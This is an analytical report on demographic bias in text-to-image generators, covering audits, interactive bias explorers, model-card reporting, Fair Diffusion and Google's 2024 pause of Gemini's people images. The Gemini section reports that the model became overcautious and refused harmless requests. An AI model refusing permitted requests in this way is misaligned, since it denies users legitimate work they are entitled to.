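By early 2025 the Hub had about 56,000 text-to-image models. In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 of them, released between August 2022 and December 2024. They found that general-purpose models became less biased over time, while models for art and anime became more biased. The survey is useful evidence of how customisation narrows a model's output. But it does not show whether stereotypes of social groups have faded, because the prompts asked for 100 random objects, not people, and the bias score counted things like missing or unrequested objects.

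*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 47,040 prompts to measure social bias in eight text-to-image models from 2022 to 2024. An AI model labelled the sex, race and age of the people in the images. Apart from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the models were fairly balanced by sex but much less so by race. For the prompt "an attractive person", the five models with published figures produced white people in 79% to 100% of images and young people in at least 99%.

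Their main score compares the mix of people in the images with population or BLS figures, and 100 is a perfect match. Stable Diffusion XL scored 89.3 and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 86.6, ahead of three of the newer models. These scores look better than they are because a system that drew only men for an evenly balanced job would still score about 85 for sex, so a gap of a few points can be substantial. The three faster versions of Stable Diffusion XL all scored below the original, at 85.8 to 87.8, which suggests that compressing a model for speed can increase its bias.

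The benchmark also tests whether a model favours one group for every prompt or links groups to status. A model that over-represents white people for both "rich" and "poor" has a general default, while one that over-represents them for "rich" and under-represents them for "poor" has learned a stereotype. All eight models leaned towards stereotypes, so adding more pictures of under-represented groups may not be enough if those pictures repeat the same associations.

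Newer open models are not reliably more diverse. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) audited four versions of Stable Diffusion using occupational prompts and 8,000 images. It found that the share of people who appeared white rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in version 3 Medium.

Commercial systems have changed more. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, asked five models for images of CEOs, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes. With neutral prompts, 70% of DALL-E 3's CEOs were women and 80% appeared Asian, almost the opposite of its predecessor's results. Each figure comes from only ten images, so the true share of women could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, also found that DALL-E 3 favoured women, and suggested that OpenAI's rewriting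 of prompts might explain it. *BAFIS* (2026) reports a nearly equal gender split for DALL-E 3, but more than 55% male faces for Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

A model's images can be balanced by gender overall and still show strong stereotypes. *BAFIS* also found a nearly equal split between men and women for FLUX.1-dev, an open model. But when Raza and colleagues gave it neutral prompts, it depicted every nurse as a woman and every software engineer as a man. The model comes close to meeting a norm of overall gender diversity but fails the norm that the gender mix should not depend on occupation.

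Raza and colleagues then added instructions to show diverse people. The share of women among the software engineers shown rose from 0% to 90% in Google's Imagen 4 and from 0% to 100% in xAI's Grok-2. Such instructions can replace one skew with another. They can also affect traits the user didn't mention. In *BiasIG*, adding "South Asian" to the prompt "tennis player" cut the share of women from 51% to 22% in one model.

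There is less evidence on the generators in use in late 2026. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a man in 73.9% of 134 images for prompts that specified no gender. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the role instead, which again suggests that wording matters a lot. These figures come from one company's product and a small sample, with one image per prompt.

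A much larger audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), covers 27 systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney 8. Its main set of 30,240 images comes from prompts that state the person's sex and ethnicity or nationality, so it tests how systems draw people from a given group rather than whom they draw by default. Another 21,060 images come from prompts that leave out at least one of the demographic, sex or occupation terms, which are closer to the Stable Bias prompts.

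## Exploring the images and reporting bias when a model is released

Audits reduce thousands of images to a few percentages, and most people who use an image generator will never read an audit. In its June 2023 newsletter, Hugging Face recommended combining interactive tools, red-teaming (deliberately prompting a system to find its failures) and documentation to find and report bias. It also cautioned that technology alone cannot solve a problem with deep social and historical roots.

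### Comparing pictures side by side

PetaPixel's *New Tool Allows Users to See Bias in AI Image Generators* (2022) dates the launch of the Diffusion Bias Explorer to late October 2022, when it covered only Stable Diffusion. Users pick one of 150 occupations, can add one of 20 adjectives, and see the resulting pictures beside those for another choice. The tool only displays pictures that Hugging Face generated in advance. The company later added DALL-E 2 and a second version of Stable Diffusion, so that users could compare systems as well as prompts.

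Luccioni announced the tool with a comparison of "ambitious CEO" and "supportive CEO". Gizmodo's *AI Image Generators Routinely Display Gender and Cultural Bias* describes the first set as men in black and blue suits and the second as equal numbers of women and men. Only the adjective differs, which suggests that Stable Diffusion associates "supportive" with women. Other comparisons showed differences beyond gender. "Modest supervisor" produced men in polo shirts or business clothes, while "modest designer" produced a mixed group, several of them apparently wearing hijabs. Luccioni also noticed that "ambitious" produced more men who appeared to be of Asian descent.

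These examples are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they measure bias poorly. Gizmodo saw nine pictures per prompt, so even the "equal" split can only be approximate. Its most striking example was "engineer", which produced only men, although women are about a fifth of US engineers. If each picture had a one-in-five chance of showing a woman, all nine would still show men about 13% of the time (0.8 to the power of 9). This assumes the pictures are independent, which they may not be, since Gizmodo noticed that some looked like the same person with a different haircut or expression. Users also choose which pairs to compare, and they are more likely to share dramatic contrasts.

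On the discussion page for Hugging Face's *DiffusionBiasExplorer*, one user opened threads titled "Bias in seeds?" and "Bias and ground truth?" A seed fixes the random noise from which a picture starts. Users cannot tell by looking at the pictures whether another seed would give a different impression, or what the pictures ought to look like. Luccioni and colleagues write that the tools were primarily for open-ended exploration rather than quantitative insight, and they used the Explorer throughout the study to check by eye the patterns that their calculations had found. Their larger sample supports the general effect of adjectives, though the shift was usually smaller than in the CEO example.

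### Average faces

Average Diffusion Faces lets the user choose an occupation and see a composite face for each text-to-image system. Software finds the face in every picture, lines the faces up by their features and averages them, so no model has to label anyone's gender or ethnicity. A blurrier composite suggests that the system generates more varied faces. On the demo page, Hugging Face points out that hairdressers look blurrier than other occupations and that the postal workers all wear caps.

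Blur is ambiguous because differences in pose, hairstyle or headgear can also cause it. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) reduces this problem by discarding faces that turn or tilt too far and scaling the rest so that the eyes are always the same distance apart. It also takes the median of each pixel instead of the average, which makes a sharper portrait but mostly hides minorities. If a pixel is light in 70% of the pictures, its median will be light, whatever the other 30% look like. A classifier labelled only six of the 40 portraits from Stable Diffusion XL as women, but that 15% does not measure the share of women in the underlying images.

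In an experiment with 291 people in the United States, Ding and colleagues found that participants recognised gender and skin-tone bias as well from portraits as from a conventional data table, and spent 32% less time looking at the portraits. The argument for average faces is therefore that lay viewers understand them quickly, but a careful audit would also publish the counts.

### Browsing by region, colour and pattern

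The identity tool shows the regions that Stable Bias uses in its calculations. A user chooses a division into 12, 24 or 48 regions, then selects one to see its images and the prompt words behind them, which makes the systems' defaults visible. With 24 regions, Hugging Face found that the fourth largest region showed people in large Native American headdresses, so a single item of costume took up a disproportionate share of the collection. Prompts that did not specify gender produced 38% of the images in a region associated with "African American" and "man", but 18% in the corresponding region for "woman". The systems' tendency to default to men was therefore not limited to images of white people.

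The profession tool has two views. In one, the user picks a system and a set of occupations and gets a table of the eight main regions, the entropy score and women's share of the workforce in BLS figures. In the other, the user picks one occupation and sees a chart comparing the systems, with example pictures from each region. The examples deliberately include poor matches. For each region, the tool shows the three pictures closest to the centre, two at about the median distance and the three that fit least well. The poor matches include pictures of text, a picture of a dog and pictures with several faces. They all count towards the percentages, but the table doesn't show this.

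Two other kinds of explorer let the user select an image, rather than a category, and see its nearest neighbours by colourfulness or visual pattern. The pattern explorer extracts small local features from every image and groups them into a vocabulary of "visual words". It then describes each image by how often each word occurs in it, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. This method needs no model trained on outside data, so it avoids introducing another model's biases.

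The explorer is good for finding costumes and settings. Luccioni and colleagues mention firefighters in red suits and nurses in blue scrubs, and the demo page describes a system that misinterpreted the occupation "stocker" as a breed of dog. Colour measurements showed that, in all three systems, pictures from prompts with "man" were less colourful on average than those for the other gender terms, a difference few people would have thought to look for. The explorer can't show whether this difference harms anyone.

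### Red-teaming

The explorers show only existing images. Red-teamers write new prompts and adapt them to what they find, so they can look for failures that nobody has listed in advance. Hugging Face considered the results useful for adding safeguards and documenting a model's limits, but in June 2023 it called the practice relatively ad hoc, and there were no benchmarks or leaderboards for it. Hugging Face knew of only one open collection of red-teaming prompts, from Anthropic, which contained only English text and was of limited use for testing image models.

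The writers also noted that failures are hard to reproduce because generation is random. With an open model, a tester can largely overcome this by recording the prompt, seed, settings and model version. A company that offers its model only as an online service may not let users control the seed, settings or version. Even a reproducible failure shows only that a system can produce a harmful picture. Estimating how often it does so requires a planned sample, so red-teaming can complement a study like Stable Bias but cannot replace it.

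### The tools' later life

Luccioni and colleagues published instructions for copying the tools and adapting them to other prompts, and people did so. Judging by its name, djc998's *DiffusionBiasExplorerEthicsClass* is a copy of the Explorer for teaching. Its owner was still editing it in about September 2025. AIML-TUDA's *FairDiffusionExplorer* adapts the Explorer to present Fair Diffusion, a method for changing the mix of people in generated images.

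The originals have fared worse. Around mid-2025, the project page of Luccioni and colleagues listed ten Spaces. Eight had runtime errors, one was asleep (paused until someone opens it), and only the executive summary was running. Some of these were duplicates of Spaces that Hugging Face kept under another account, so the page alone overstates the losses. Under that other account, the original *DiffusionBiasExplorer* was running in December 2024 and *Average_diffusion_faces* in March 2025. But the profession tool, *DiffusionClustering*, had a runtime error in August 2024, and the identity tool, *DiffusionFaceClustering*, had one a year later.

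Interactive tools evidently need someone to maintain them. The Fair Diffusion copy was running in April 2026, about ten months after its owners had updated its code and software requirements. Even when the Explorer works, it shows only images that three systems generated in 2022 and early 2023, so it is now closer to an archive than a test of current models.

A tool for journalists solves the second problem by generating new pictures. Hugging Face's *New AI bias detection tool for artificial images* describes how a user types any prompt, picks one of six models and gets ten pictures, with a grid of skin tones and another that marks each person as a man or a woman. The announcement places the tool "in line with" Stable Bias, but the tool uses the method that Stable Bias was designed to avoid. According to IRCAI's *Text-to-Image Bias*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, the tool detects gender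 with BLIP, which Stable Bias had used only with an open question. The labels give a reporter a quick, readable result, but they force every figure into one of two categories. The tool, *text-to-image-bias*, was running in May 2026.

Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models*, tried to combine free prompts with careful viewing. Their tool, ViBEx, starts from two contrasting prompts, such as "picture that shows a woman" and "picture that shows a man", and generates 50 images for each. The user then types any property, such as "smiling", and CLIP scores how well each image matches it. The tool turns the average scores for the two sets into an estimate:

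leaning towards "woman" = average score for "woman" images ÷ (average score for "woman" images + average score for "man" images)

If the averages were 0.66 and 0.60, the result would be about 0.52, a slight lean towards women. This result is not the share of smiling people who are women. ViBEx displays it as a colour and lets the user inspect the images, because CLIP makes mistakes. For example, when the researchers tested "black person", CLIP's best match was a dark silhouette.

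Three experts used ViBEx to look for gender bias in Stable Diffusion 3 and listed 20 possible associations. Some were familiar, such as "boss" with men, and others were less expected, such as "black and white" pictures with men. The finding that "happy" leaned towards men came from a reverse test, in which the tool generates pictures of a happy person and CLIP scores whether they better match a text describing a man or one describing a woman. ViBEx generates only five pictures for such a test, so Eschner and colleagues followed the sessions with a conventional analysis of the gender findings. This is a sensible approach because it uses a larger sample to test the associations that people suggest.

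### Publishing results with the weights

In June 2023, Hugging Face proposed that when developers release a model's weights, they also publish what they learned from exploration and red-teaming in the model card. A model card is a document that states a model's uses, limits and evaluation results. Timing matters for open models because a developer cannot recall the files once other people have downloaded them. People can use a card published at release to choose a model, but an audit that appears a year later mostly describes products they have already built.

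One bias score cannot serve both the graphic designer and the forensic artist in the newsletter's comparison. A model card would be more useful to both if it listed the prompts the developer tested and the uses the results do not cover. It also needs updating for every customised version, since the DreamShaper results showed how much these can differ from the base model.

The proposal fits the company's wider approach to openness. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from March 2023, rejected an all-or-nothing view of open releases and said that the company judges possible harm case by case, considering where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. If users flag a model as high-risk, the company may make it less visible, ask the owner to restrict access, or disable it. The company also said that it documents the most-downloaded models with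 cards covering social impacts, biases and out-of-scope uses, which leaves the documentation of less popular models to the people who upload them.

Hugging Face made a similar argument when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on AI accountability policy. According to the newsletter, its response stressed documentation, transparency, open collaboration and access for outside groups. Outside access is an important addition to documentation because a developer who writes the card also decides what to leave out.

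The newsletter acknowledges a serious gap in the plan, which was the lack of standard benchmarks or datasets for measuring bias in text-to-image systems. It suggests that cards could report several metrics in parallel as researchers develop them. Benchmarks now exist, including the one by Luo and colleagues, but researchers still use different prompts, labels and reference populations. As a result, readers may be unable to compare the scores on two cards, even if both are reported honestly.

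### Whether model cards report bias

Many model cards on the Hub now mention bias. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that about 60% addressed bias and fairness, often superficially, while more than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. *Learning From the Best* (2026) sampled 18 popular cards, 12 of which had material on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse. The sample included the card for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a section on bias. Popular models are probably better documented than most, so neither result should be taken to represent the whole Hub.

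A risk-related heading also doesn't guarantee that a model card describes any risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reports that in a snapshot up to 2022, 367 of the 4,546 cards with risk-related sections had no information about risks in those sections.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) measures reporting more broadly but more crudely. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model. Among roughly 98,000 models, about 17% had an entry for technical limitations and 10% had one for safety risks. None had an entry for intended use, although the Stable Diffusion card clearly describes it, so the low figures partly reflect what the software could extract. The missing entries still make it harder to compare bias reports across the Hub automatically.

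In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias was declining. Outside evaluators covered bias more widely and more rigorously. In interviews, developers said they prioritized reporting on social impacts only when it helped with adoption or legal compliance.

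None of these studies separates out text-to-image models, so the exact rate for them is uncertain. The overall results are still discouraging for a voluntary scheme. Luccioni and colleagues complained in 2023 that model cards often describe bias only in broad terms, and adding a bias section to more cards would not by itself solve that problem. Reuel and colleagues recommend mandatory transparency for developers, stronger independent evaluation, and shared infrastructure for collecting outside results. Shared infrastructure would suit the Hub particularly well, since a card could then link to tests that the developer did not run.

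### Whose values a model should carry

Developers who report a model's bias still have to decide what to do about it. Hugging Face discusses the option of building models that represent society "as we wish it to be", and asks who "we" are. Values differ between cultures and change over time, and the people a model already under-represents may have the least say in defining the ideal.

Fair Diffusion lets the user decide how often generated pictures show, for example, women or men. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, including Luccioni, describe the method in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (2024). It adds a term to the guidance formula that steers Stable Diffusion towards its prompt. At each denoising step, this term pushes the picture towards one description, such as "female person", and away from another, such as "male person". The software chooses the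 direction for each picture at random, according to proportions set by the user. The method needs no retraining and changes little else in the picture.

Fair Diffusion was tested on more than 150 occupations from the Explorer's list, with 250 pictures for each and a target of an even gender split. A classifier labelled the results. For typical occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was well outside the target range of 46% to 54% women. Fair Diffusion brought the medians into that range, both for occupations with mostly women in the training data and for those with mostly men. Individual occupations still varied, and "dishwasher" went wrong because the model also drew the appliance. The classifier recognised only two genders, so the experiment does not show how well the method represents anyone else.

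Friedrich and colleagues chose the equal split for their test, and they stress that fairness is subjective. The method accepts any proportions, including ones that make a stereotype worse. They also propose using a lookup table to recognise prompts such as "firefighter" and apply the instructions automatically. If a company builds the table into its product, the company chooses the values instead of the person typing the prompt, who may never see them.

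Such a correction went wrong at Google, which in February 2024 paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app, three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the Google senior vice president responsible, acknowledged that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. Over time the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

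Raghavan defended the original aim. He wrote that someone who asks for football players may want a range of people, while someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" should get exactly that. The distinction is reasonable, but a system has to infer it from context. A prompt can indicate who should appear by naming a time and place, even if it doesn't name a gender or ethnicity. Fair Diffusion's lookup table would have the same problem if it matched "soldier" and ignored the century.

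Recognizing context better would fix the historical pictures but would still leave the newsletter's question open for ordinary ones. Google said it showed a range of people because its users come from all over the world. However, any range of football players includes different groups in some proportion, and Raghavan did not say what the proportions should be or who at Google had chosen them.
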